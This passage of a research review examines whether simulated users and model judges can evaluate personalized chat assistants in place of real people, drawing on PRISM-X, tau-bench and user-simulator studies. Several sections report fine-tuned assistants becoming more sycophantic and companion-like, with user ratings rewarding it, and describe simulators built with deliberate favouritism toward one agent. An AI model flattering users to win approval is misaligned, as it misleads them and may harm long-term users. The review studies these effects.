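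A much larger test suggests that newer models still miss many bad reactions. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models could predict if users of a Chinese assistant had reacted well or badly to a response, without any description of the user. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, was correct in 75.3% of 2,000 cases. It recognized 89.1% of the good reactions but only 61.5% of the bad ones, and all 26 models were better at recognizing good reactions than bad ones. The most common problem with the responses users reacted badly to was excessive length.

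Some of the negative labels came from behaviour such as repeating a question, not from users' stated opinions. But a lenient judge would understate the benefit of a personalization method that mainly prevents bad experiences, because it would rate many of the responses the method replaced as good. Hong and colleagues reduced this bias by training a reward model on user feedback. The model correctly identified 72.4% of the bad experiences and 82.1% of the good ones.

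### Past judgements instead of descriptions

If descriptions omit the relevant tastes, a judge might learn them from the person's earlier decisions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators, who compared responses for helpfulness or harmlessness and could choose neither. Afterwards, they watched recordings of their work and explained their decisions aloud. Models then predicted each annotator's other judgements from up to eight past ones.

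In the configuration the team recommends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received eight of an annotator's past judgements with the spoken reasons for them. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness. Random guessing would score 33%. The examples did contain information specific to the annotator, since replacing them with someone else's lowered accuracy by about three points on harmlessness and four on helpfulness across all the configurations. Records of clicks and reading times, which are cheaper to collect than explanations, usually made the predictions worse.

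Even with this improvement, the models did not reliably beat a simple rule that always predicts an annotator's most frequent answer. Their accuracy was 1.9 points below the rule's on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. The study used older models and did not measure how consistently the annotators repeated their judgements, so we can't tell from it how much room for improvement remained.

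He and colleagues found that the models were barely better than random guessing on the pairs that matter most for personalization, those on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The models gave that annotator's answer 37% of the time on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Annotators who disagreed with the majority more often were also harder to predict overall, with correlations of −0.46 and −0.68 between their rate of disagreement and the models' accuracy. A simulated judge built this way would be least reliable for users who often disagree with the majority.

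## A matched experiment with 530 people and their simulated counterparts

In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked 530 people to judge four chat models, then had a language model play each person and judge the same four. One of the four had learned from the participants' earlier choices. The experiment tests whether personalization helped the participants and whether simulated users would have led a researcher to the same answer.

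The participants came from PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues introduced in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (NeurIPS 2024). In late 2023 they answered a survey about themselves and what they wanted from AI, then held up to seven conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. According to *PEARL* (2026), PRISM is the only public dataset that tracks individual users, records their stated preferences and has them score several answers to the same prompt.

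In September 2025, 530 of the 1,500 participants returned. They came from 52 countries, although 42% were from the UK or the US, and they resembled the full sample in age, gender and education. The share using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. What they wanted from an assistant seems to have changed less. When they reread the description of an ideal assistant they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still represented them. Agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance, but most edits were small.

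### Four models and four conversations

Three of the models started from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The generic model was Llama without training on PRISM. The pooled model was trained further with DPO on the choices of all PRISM participants together. The individually tuned model was trained on the same data with the same settings, but used P-DPO, which adds a learned embedding for each user. Comparing it with the pooled model therefore isolates the effect of personalization.

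The prompted model received information about the participant as text, with no training on PRISM. The text contained either demographics alone or demographics plus the participant's description of an ideal assistant and a GPT-4o summary of their past choices. The model ran on Llama 8B for some participants and Llama 70B for others. All four models had instructions to keep their answers to around 50 words.

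Each participant completed four trials, talking to all four models at once in each. One trial could be about anything, one was about the participant's values, one about a controversial subject and one about their emotional wellbeing. The original PRISM had no conversations about wellbeing, so the wellbeing trial tested whether the training carried over to a new subject.

In each trial, the participant sent one message and saw four models' answers side by side, in random positions and without the models' names. The participant picked a favourite, then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes. Afterwards they ranked the models, rated each from 0 to 100, and gave the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. They also rated how likely each model was to have knowledge of their preferences.

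### What people preferred

| | Individually tuned | Pooled | Generic | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trials in which its first answer was the favourite | 31.8% | 28.5% | 22.0% | 17.7% |
| Estimated chance of ranking first after the conversation | 31% | 30% | 22% | 17% |
| Rating, compared with the generic model | +5.8 | +4.3 | – | −3.6 |
| Weekly payment, compared with the generic model | +$0.43 | +$0.33 | – | −$0.22 |
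| Perceived knowledge of the user, compared with the generic model | +7.0 | +5.5 | – | −3.9 |
| Average length of first answer, in characters | 355 | 355 | 306 | 262 |

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the generic one, and the advantage was about the same for every kind of conversation, including the new one. But three quarters of the gain in ratings came from pooled training. Individual tuning added only 1.46 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 2.8. The final rankings did not clearly separate the two models, with people preferring the individually tuned model to the pooled one an estimated 51% of the time (interval 49% to 53%).

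P-DPO did much better in Li and colleagues' simulated test, where GPT-4o played PRISM participants and preferred P-DPO to a pooled model in 62% to 66% of comparisons. A developer who saw only that result would have expected a clear benefit, but the real participants barely noticed one. The two tests also differ in ways other than the judge.

The prompted model did worse than the generic one even though it had information about the participant. People also thought it the least likely to know their preferences, below even the pooled model, which had no information about them. They seem to have described whatever they liked as personalized. In 79% of trials, the first answer they preferred was also the one that felt most personalized. Asking users whether an assistant seems to know their preferences is therefore a poor test of personalization.

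Most of the prompted model's low rating came from its 70B version. In the published regressions, the 8B version scored about 58 points, close to the generic model's 59, while the 70B version scored about 52. However, the final rankings showed no clear difference between the two sizes. Using a full summary in the prompt instead of only demographics made little difference. Kirk and colleagues caution that they did not optimize the prompts and that prompting probably works better with leading models, so the result is not a general argument against prompting.

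### Length and flattery

Participants liked longer answers. Each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57. Adjusting for length removed almost all of the pooled model's advantage over the generic one in first answers, while the individually tuned model kept a small advantage. It also removed the prompted model's disadvantage. In the ratings, the same kind of adjustment cut the gap between the individually tuned and pooled models from about 1.5 points to 0.7. This may overcorrect, because people also write more to a model they like, which makes the conversation longer.

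The answers were only about 45 to 60 words long, so a preference for the longer ones doesn't mean that people want more text from an assistant that already writes several paragraphs. In *UXBench*, excessive length was the most common problem with the answers that users disliked.

Fine-tuning also changed the style of the answers. GPT-5.4 rated them from 1 to 10 on several traits, and the fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher on sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement), 0.63 points higher on relationship-seeking (presenting themselves as companions instead of tools), and 0.46 points higher on specificity.

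At equal length, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each extra point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for relationship-seeking. Kirk and colleagues worry that flattery and companionship may harm people who use such a model for months. Ratings given after a few minutes can't measure that harm, so a simulated user that reproduces them perfectly can't either.

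### Why individual tuning added so little

One likely reason is that PRISM has too little data on each person. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to predict which answers PRISM participants had preferred in conversations held back from training. Information about the participant improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a stronger pooled model. Participants differed in lasting ways, especially in how much they favored longer answers, but a median of six conversations each was too few to estimate those preferences well.

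Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the pooled model may already have been partly personalized, if participants returned to the subjects and style they had used two years earlier. On either explanation, the small gain shows only that one method, with about six conversations per person, could add little to a good pooled model, not that people lack individual tastes.

### Two ways to simulate the participants

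GPT-4o simulated each participant using a persona that contained their demographics, their self-description and their description of an ideal assistant.

In the transcript simulation, GPT-4o received all four transcripts from one of the person's trials and ranked the models. In the conversation simulation, it received only the instructions for the trial. It then wrote its own messages to the four models, for as many turns as the person had taken, and ranked the models. A benchmark without human data would have to work this way. The comparison with people covers 1,855 trials from 497 participants, after Kirk and colleagues removed trials with technical errors.

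A persona of this kind describes what people believe they want, which can be a poor predictor of what they reward. Chen and colleagues found that the priorities participants stated in the PRISM survey, such as factuality or creativity, did not predict how much they rewarded length. But participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings. Adding a few such requests to a persona might improve it more than adding a paragraph about the person's values.

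### What a correlation of 0.99 can hide

To compare overall preferences, Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the human rankings and to each set of simulated rankings. It assigns every chat model *j* a positive number λ, called its worth, such that

$$P(j \text{ ranks first})=\frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

If the worths add up to 1, a worth of 0.31 means a 31% chance of ranking first among the four. The human worths correlated at 0.99 with those from the transcript simulation and at 0.98 with those from the conversation simulation. In both simulations, as with people, the two fine-tuned models ranked highest, the generic model third, and the prompted model last.

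The transcript simulation, however, ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one, reversing the human order on the only comparison that isolates personalization. Such a reversal barely changes a correlation over four models. Two invented simulators show this, one that swaps the worths of the top two models and one that makes them equal.

| | People | Invented: top two swapped | Invented: top two equal |
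|---|---|---|---|
| Individually tuned | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.305 |
| Pooled | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.305 |
| Generic | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Prompted | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Correlation with people | – | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The correlation depends almost entirely on the wide gaps between the fine-tuned models and the other two, so a simulator with no information about the effect of personalization would still score 0.998. The typical error in the simulated worths was 0.010 for the transcript simulation and 0.012 for the conversation simulation, about as large as the difference the simulations were meant to detect, which was about 0.01.

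A high correlation was also easy to achieve without simulating anyone. The average lengths of the models' first answers correlate at 0.99 with the human worths, so a script that counted characters would have matched people's overall preferences about as well as GPT-4o did. People cared about more than length, but ranking the models by length happened to give the same order as ranking them by people's preferences.

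The reversal is not a serious error, because the human participants barely distinguished between the two fine-tuned models. For the same reason, the conversation simulation's correct ordering of the two is only weak evidence of its accuracy, since random guessing would get the order right half the time. PRISM-X also can't show whether simulated users would detect a large benefit from personalization, because the real participants did not experience one.

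In another simulation, GPT-4o began each conversation with the participant's real opening message. It ranked the prompted model above the generic one, although people chose the generic model in 57% of comparisons, a statistically clear preference. The simulation's worths still correlated at 0.95 with the human ones.

Apart from that one swap, there was little sign that simulated users favoured the prompted model, even though it received much of the same text as they did. But a 50-word answer leaves little room to use a profile, and simulated users penalized short answers about as much as people did. PRISM-X is therefore a weak test of whether simulated users favour methods that are given the persona.

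### Matching individual rankings

For individual trials, Kirk and colleagues compared the simulated ranking with the person's own using Kendall's τ. Four models form six pairs. If *C* is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and *D* the number they put in opposite orders, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{6}$$

Suppose a participant ranks the models as individually tuned, pooled, generic, prompted, and the simulated user ranks them as pooled, generic, individually tuned, prompted. They agree on four of the six pairs, because both rank the pooled model above the generic one and the prompted model last. They disagree about whether the individually tuned model is better than the pooled one and whether it is better than the generic one. So τ is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, and the simulated user's first choice is also different from the participant's.

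The table adds a baseline that uses the same ranking for everyone, the order people preferred overall. Its figures follow from the published Plackett–Luce estimates.

| Source of the ranking | Average τ | Pairs in the person's order | Favourite matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Conversation simulation | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The same ranking for everyone | about 0.18 | 59% | about 31% |
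| Transcript simulation | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |

Both simulations beat random guessing but fall far short of people's agreement with themselves. The conversation simulation ordered fewer pairs correctly than a baseline that uses a single ranking for everyone, and it identified the favourite about as often. Its personas therefore gave no visible help in predicting which person would like which model. The baseline has an advantage because its ranking comes from the human results, but a simulation would have to beat it to show that it captures differences between individuals.

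The transcript simulation did beat it, by about nine percentage points on favourites. That may not reflect knowledge of individuals either, because some answers are better by almost anyone's standards. In the earlier test on PRISM choices, a description of the person had improved GPT-4's accuracy only slightly. The transcripts also contain the participant's replies to each model, which may reveal how much they liked it. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every simulation used the participant's own profile. Repeating the ranking with no persona, or with someone else's, would separate them.

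The ceiling is also uncertain, because participants gave the ranking and the ratings behind the 68.8% in the same trial and could easily remember one while giving the other. In the small study that retested people after three days, they repeated 68% of their choices, compared with 79% of pairs here. The tasks differ, but if the 68% rate applied to PRISM-X, the ceiling for τ would be 0.36, much closer to the transcript simulation's 0.22.

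### Position bias

Kirk and colleagues randomized the order of the models, so without position bias each position would have received about 25% of first places. People gave each position between 23% and 29%, with a slight preference for the one furthest right. GPT-4o strongly favoured the first-listed model. In the conversation simulation, it ranked that model first in 44.9% of trials and the last-listed one first in 7.2%. In the transcript simulation, the figures were 33.8% and 15.0%.

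The excess for the first position means that in at least a fifth of the conversation simulation's trials, the favourite depended on the order of the list. Randomizing the order keeps this from favouring any one model over many trials, but in a single trial the effect is the same as a random error. This helps explain how a simulation can recover the overall ranking and still be wrong about most individuals. If a benchmark always listed its new method first, the method could appear to win without being any better.

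Collecting several rankings for each trial, with the models in different orders, should average out much of this error. The low individual accuracy in PRISM-X may therefore come partly from this fixable error and partly from missing information about the participants.

### Narrower topics and more eager users

Given the same instructions, people and simulated users talked about different things. Simulated users tended to discuss familiar policy debates, such as remote work, universal basic income and work–life balance. Only people raised abortion, Israel and Palestine, or immigration to the UK. Kirk and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training, which makes models less likely to start such conversations. People also asked about recent events that GPT-4o's training data did not include.

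Simulated users also resembled one another much more than people did. The team converted each user's messages into embeddings and measured the distance between every pair of users within each group. The two groups' distances barely overlapped in any of the four kinds of conversation. The difference was largest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most.

Narrow topics could distort a test of personalization even if the simulated judgements were accurate. When everyone asks about remote work, the pooled model gets fewer clues from users' questions and becomes a weaker baseline. The test would also leave out subjects where people disagree sharply about what makes a good answer.

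GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 as well, and the differences in style were large.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering or agreeing with the assistant | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Treating the assistant as a companion | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal information | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Sounding natural | 7.3 | 2.3 |

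People wrote in fragments and made grammatical mistakes. The simulated users wrote polished prose, even though their instructions asked for a casual tone. Some other differences probably come from the instructions, which told GPT-4o to reflect its assigned traits and preferences as it chatted. A different prompt might make the simulated users repeat profile details less often without making them better at predicting what people like.

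None of the four models in PRISM-X built a profile of the user during the conversation, so the extra personal information gave no method an obvious advantage. That information would matter more in a test of assistants that learn about the user as they talk.

The assistants also behaved differently with simulated users. The same four models gave answers that were more opinionated by 1.25 points out of 10, more specific by 0.85 points and more sycophantic by 0.41 points. In a simulated test, the judge therefore rates somewhat different answers from those that real users would receive, and a more accurate judge would not correct this.

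### Feedback between user and assistant

Small differences in each message can build up over a conversation. To study this, Kirk and colleagues took conversations with the two fine-tuned models where the user wrote at least three messages, and scored each message for sycophancy and relationship-seeking. They then predicted each side's score from its own earlier score and the other side's preceding message.

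In conversations with real people, the user's and the model's sycophancy reinforced each other. Each extra point of sycophancy in a user's message was associated with 0.15 more points in the model's reply, and each extra point in that reply was associated with 0.06 more points in the user's next message. With simulated users, the model's influence on the user was the same, but each extra point of sycophancy from the user was associated with 0.08 fewer points in the model's reply.

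Relationship-seeking showed a similar change. People and models each became a little warmer after a warm message from the other. Simulated users stayed friendly whatever the model wrote, and their friendlier messages tended to get slightly cooler replies.

These are correlations, and each is small. But a developer might well use simulated conversations to check whether an assistant and its users encourage each other's flattery. With these simulated users, the developer would have seen the assistant become less flattering, although it became more flattering with real people.

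### How far the results extend

PRISM-X tested only one personalized training method, on a small model that wrote short answers. Simulated users would more easily get the comparison right if a method produced a larger benefit for people. The style scores also came from a language model. Kirk and colleagues confirmed that its scores were mostly consistent when it graded the same conversations again, but this doesn't show that people would give the same scores. The scores for how natural the simulated users sounded were the least consistent, but the inconsistency is too small to explain the five-point gap.

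The simulator was GPT-4o, already an older model when the paper appeared in May 2026, given a written persona. Kirk and colleagues call this approach widely used but relatively naive, and note that researchers have since trained simulators specifically to behave like people. Position bias and polished prose may be largely faults of this one simulator. But a newer model given the same profile would still have to infer a person's reaction to a particular answer from their demographics and a few sentences about their values.

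## Simulated conversations and attempts to make simulators more realistic

PRISM-X's simulated users wrote polished, eager messages, but the experiment did not isolate how much this changed the assistants' scores. Two studies of customer service agents come closer, because each ran the same agent on the same tasks with human customers and, separately, with simulated ones.

Both used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an online shop or an airline. Each customer follows written instructions, for example to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent can look up and change orders. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state and its messages include any information the customer needed.

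These tests measure whether an agent completes a task, not whether its answers suit a particular person. The human participants pursued the same assigned goals as the simulated users. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) adds that τ-bench's simulated user cannot decline its goal, because it ends the conversation only when the goal is satisfied. The two studies can still show how much an agent's score depends on how users communicate. This also matters for personalization, because a method that learns during a conversation depends on what the user writes.

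### The same tasks with people and simulated customers

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) first varied only the model that played the customer. A GPT-4o agent completed 67.0% of the 115 shop tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 was the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was. Two equally good agents could therefore score about nine points apart if their developers used different simulators. The newer model's training data may also have included the benchmark, which would make this gap harder to interpret.

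The team then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most of the nine groups had about 40 people. Each person completed four tasks from a set of 18, which had three tasks at each of six difficulty levels. The levels were based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user.

The agent's overall success rate was similar with simulated users (50%) and American participants (45.2%), but the rates differed more when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had succeeded with simulated users. It succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time. The average gap across the six groups, called the calibration error, was 15.1 percentage points.

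Part of this error probably comes from how the team chose the tasks. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a success rate, so a task that failed all five would sometimes succeed in new runs with the same simulator. If true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, such a task would succeed about 14% of the time. Under the same assumption, comparing the simulator's new runs with its own earlier results would give a calibration error of about 9 points.

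Differences between groups of people do not have this problem. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for White Americans who mainly spoke Standard American English, but only 39.4% for Black Americans who mainly spoke African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It reached 19 percentage points among people aged 55 and over, although that group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Race and dialect coincided in this sample, so the study cannot show that dialect itself caused the failures.

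The simulated success rate of 50% was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English and about 11 points too high for the other group. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for the other group. A developer who tested only with simulated users would not have known that the agent served one group much worse.

Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent completed 46.2% of tasks for Indians, 43.5% for Kenyans and 43.7% for Nigerians, and these differences were not statistically significant. The team also gave the simulated user a local first name and a home in Mumbai, Nairobi or Lagos. This reduced the calibration error for India by 7.9 points, raised it for Kenya by 8.6 and barely changed it for Nigeria. Chance may explain some of these changes, because each new simulation also moved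 tasks between difficulty levels.

Conversations with simulated users and with people also failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failures from each group and blamed the agent alone for 49% of those with simulated users, compared with 24% of those with people. People misunderstood their instructions, or followed only some of them, more often than simulated users did.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison of 451 Americans and 31 simulators on all 165 of the benchmark's shop and airline tasks. An agent running on GPT-5.2 succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

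The researchers attribute the higher rates to simulated users being too cooperative. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of people's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the human participant gave details only when the agent asked and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences with all the relevant context and needed three.

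Zhou, Sun and colleagues summarized such differences in an index from 0 to 100, which averages six scores. Four scores compare the users' messages, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares users' ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The message scores compare averages over all users, so a simulator could do well on them without resembling any particular person.

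Simulated users also gave the agent higher ratings. GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for human-likeness on a three-point scale, and were also higher for willingness to use the agent again. People's judgments of whether a task had succeeded often differed from τ-bench's scores. They judged 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures to be successful, and 33% of those scored as successes to be failed or only partly successful. Task success on the benchmark is therefore a poor measure of a user's satisfaction, and a worse measure of which of two answer styles they prefer.

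### Simulators that learn from real users

One objection is that these failures are specific to crude simulators. Most of the simulators were general-purpose assistants given a short prompt, and they had been trained to be clear, thorough and helpful, which many customers are not.

Better instructions alone did not make simulated users realistic. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* describes a similar result from ConvApparel, a Google dataset of shopping conversations. The prompt told simulated shoppers to quit if they became too annoyed, but they still did not behave like real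 shoppers.

Researchers have therefore trained models on real conversations. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used about 344,000 conversations from WildChat to train UserLM, a model that writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. It also learned to end the conversation when the real user had. UserLM based its messages on a short description of the user's general goal, written by GPT-4o.

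UserLM's style is much closer to people's. It assigned higher probability to real messages from PRISM, which it was not trained on, with a perplexity of 7.4 compared with 20.8 for the best rival (lower is better). Its opening messages were also as varied as real ones, with 94.6% unique words in pairwise comparisons, compared with 94.0% for people and 74.4% for GPT-4o. But UserLM is given only a general goal, so these gains are in matching how users write as a population, not what a particular user prefers.

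When UserLM replaced a GPT-4o simulator in coding and mathematics conversations, the success rate of a GPT-4o assistant fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But a harder simulator is not necessarily more accurate. On τ-bench, UserLM produced lower success rates than people did, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to its difficulty in following complex instructions. UserLM also sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent, and its index was 62.0, below that of many ordinary assistants.

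HumanLM aims to predict what a specific person would say. Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, argue that training a model to imitate someone's text teaches it the wrong things. It may learn that a user likes emojis but still predict the opposite of their opinion. HumanLM learns to describe six aspects of the user's likely state of mind: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and way of communicating. During training, a judge model compares each description with what the person wrote and gives closer descriptions higher rewards. The trained model reasons about these states before it writes a response.

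The researchers tested HumanLM on news comments, book reviews, emails and other texts by real people. A judge model picked out up to three main points in each real response and scored how well the simulated one covered them, with a penalty for unsupported additions. HumanLM scored on average 16.3% higher, in relative terms, than the best alternative for each dataset. Its average score was still low, at 13.2 out of 100 compared with 9.5 for the same model without the training, so it missed most of what people said.

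The gain was smallest on conversations with AI assistants, the dataset closest to personalized alignment, where the score rose from 5.8 to 6.1. The researchers could not identify the users in that dataset reliably enough to build profiles, so HumanLM's only information about a user was the conversation.

Wu and colleagues also asked 111 people to reply to a Reddit post about a personal dilemma, then compare their reply with three simulated ones based on a profile of them. HumanLM's reply was judged the most similar by 41.4% of participants, compared with 30.6% and 27.9% for the alternatives. This is better evidence that HumanLM can imitate a particular person than a similarity in style would be, but some of its advantage may come from predicting what most people would say about the dilemma. The test also concerns people's opinions, which may be a poor guide to the kind of answer they want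 from an assistant.

The third approach keeps an ordinary model and searches for better personas. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) starts with a program that writes several personas for each task. A language model repeatedly edits the program, and the search keeps versions whose simulated users write in human-like ways and cover the range of real users. The search measures both with 19 features of the messages, such as their length and how often they express frustration. The resulting instructions are concrete, such as to leave the order number out of the opening message or to provide only one requested detail at a time.

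The combined score for human-likeness and coverage rose by 28 to 72 points out of 100, depending on the benchmark. People who read shop conversations judged the simulated customers human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator. However, the search had optimized the combined score directly. That score improved most on WildChat conversations, from 4 to 76, close to the 85 for real users. A separate measure of how closely average behaviour matched people's rose only from 37 to 50, compared with 81 for real users.

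These evolved personas reproduce a group's style and behaviour, but none represents a real individual, so the gains are not evidence that the simulated users would like the same answers as particular people. The personas may still be useful for training. In 239 conversations with 36 people, an agent trained partly with these personas completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only with the default simulator. Assuming each agent had half of the conversations, a simple comparison of these rates does not rule out chance, although the paper reports a larger effect after accounting for differences between tasks.

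Two papers from October 2026 focus on users' judgements and on individual users. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) compared simulated ratings with the ratings real users gave in 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents. At every model size tested, trained simulators' ratings correlated better with real users' ratings than prompted simulators' ratings did. Such training could improve simulated judges, though part of the correlation may come from conversations that almost anyone would rate as good or bad.

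*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) trains a model to write descriptions from which a simulator can recreate a particular user. A judge model scores how closely the simulated user resembles the real one. The researchers checked the judge on 100 pairs of simulated conversations and agreed with it in 88 cases about which conversation was more faithful. They used only pairs that the judge had scored differently, which probably made agreement easier. Their labels were also third-person judgements of visible behaviour, so the check does not show whether the same responses would have satisfied the original user.

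### Newer models and subtler failures

Recent models still have this problem, though to considerably different degrees. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (November 2026) took real conversations in which a user had stated a position and compared the user's actual next message with simulated ones. It measured how much more often real and simulated users pushed back when the assistant challenged their position than when it endorsed it. The main GPT simulator changed its behaviour between the two cases far less than people did, and often just repeated its request. Another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

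The main simulator seemed to react more to whether the assistant was correct than to whether it disagreed with the user. The simulator sometimes corrected the position it was supposed to hold. This would be a serious fault in a simulated user with unusual views, because the model's judgement would replace the person's. Showing the simulator real examples did not help, but instructions that limited its knowledge made its reactions to disagreement much more natural.

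The tests that researchers use to check simulators can also miss some faults. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Terra replay real sessions in which people worked with an agent on websites, games and other projects. It then introduced ten faults, such as replacing the simulated user's goal, or making the user accept broken work or forgive one particular agent's mistakes. Of four existing sets of tests adapted to these sessions, two detected six of the faults, one detected five, and the one from the earlier study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues detected none.

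All four tests failed to detect the favouritism, although it changed the agents' scores and ranks. A simulated user can therefore pass such tests and still favour one method. A new set of tests by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the faults and the tests.

They also compared six simulators on 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the best at reproducing users' collective behaviour or at preserving each user's goals, constraints and manner.

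### Whether realism makes a better evaluator

In results from τ-bench, too, simulated users that acted more like people in some respect did not always give more accurate estimates of an agent's success rate. GPT-4o's communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's. Yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 points across difficulty levels, not much more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people. GPT-5.1's reactions to errors were much closer to people's than GPT-4o's were, but the agent's success rates with GPT-5.1 were off by 17.2 points.

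*SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested the relationship directly for search engines by comparing four simulated searchers with real search sessions, using two datasets. The study used a classifier to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones, where an AUC of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance. Each simulator also ranked ten search systems, and Kendall's τ measures how closely its ranking agrees with one based on known relevance judgements.

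| How the simulated searcher behaves | AUC, TREC sessions | Ranking τ, TREC | AUC, AOL sessions | Ranking τ, AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks according to position and relevance | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Reads down the list until satisfied | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Clicks according to position only | 0.75 | −0.07 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Imitates a language model's habits | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

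In the AOL data, two simulators were about equally easy to tell from real users, but one ranked the systems well and the other was useless for ranking them. In the TREC data, the simulator that imitates a language model was the easiest to detect and produced the best ranking. Across 48 runs, the correlation between ease of detection, measured by AUC, and ranking agreement was 0.09.

Other measures of realism better predicted how well a simulator ranked systems. Simulators that clicked about as far down the results as real users did tended to rank systems better, with a correlation of −0.43 between the difference in click depth and ranking agreement. For a measure based on whole sequences of actions, the correlation was −0.40. Zerhoudi concludes that realism is necessary for a good evaluator but not sufficient. The TREC result casts doubt on whether it is necessary, since the least realistic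 simulator ranked the systems best.

These correlations are rough guides at most. The 48 runs repeat only four simulators on two datasets, and no correlation with a distance measure was significant in the TREC data alone. None of the simulators was an actual language model, and the ten search systems were artificial mixtures of correct rankings and random noise. Good evaluators differed from bad ones mostly in whether they responded to relevance at all.

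*AutoSim* is a cleaner test because Zerhoudi and colleagues made one simulator more realistic and checked what changed. By default, the simulator's messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users, and a classifier told the two apart with an AUC of 0.88. The best prompt lowered the AUC only to 0.84. The team then fine-tuned a small model on real messages. In each of four further rounds, the model wrote several candidate messages, and the team trained it on the ones the classifier rated most human. The AUC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, and three human readers could not identify the simulated users either.

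This improved the estimate of how well search worked for users, but not the ranking of search systems. The ranking was already good, and it came from a separate part of the simulator that judged whether passages were relevant, so more natural messages could not affect it. The table shows how much higher simulated queries scored than real ones on a quality scale from 0 to 1, for a collection where real queries scored only 0.016.

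| Source of the query | Average words | Overestimate of search quality |
|---|---|---|
| Default simulator | 28 | 0.136 |
| Simulator told to be brief | 9 | 0.087 |
| Default query cut to a realistic length | 11 | 0.071 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 12 | 0.014 |

Imitating the length of real queries removed only part of the error. The fine-tuned simulator's remaining overestimate was too small to distinguish from zero. When real users found nothing relevant, the fine-tuned simulator found something relevant 14% of the time and the default simulator 57%. On an easier collection, none of the simulators had a detectable bias.

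Even the fine-tuned simulator matched users better as a group than individually. The quality of its results had a correlation of 0.44 with the quality of the real user's results on the same turn. The reference messages came from the organizers of a search competition, who may not write exactly like ordinary users.

### From relevance to taste

Rankings of search systems depend on judgements most people share, so *AutoSim*'s success with these rankings does not show that a simulator could distinguish one user's tastes from another's.

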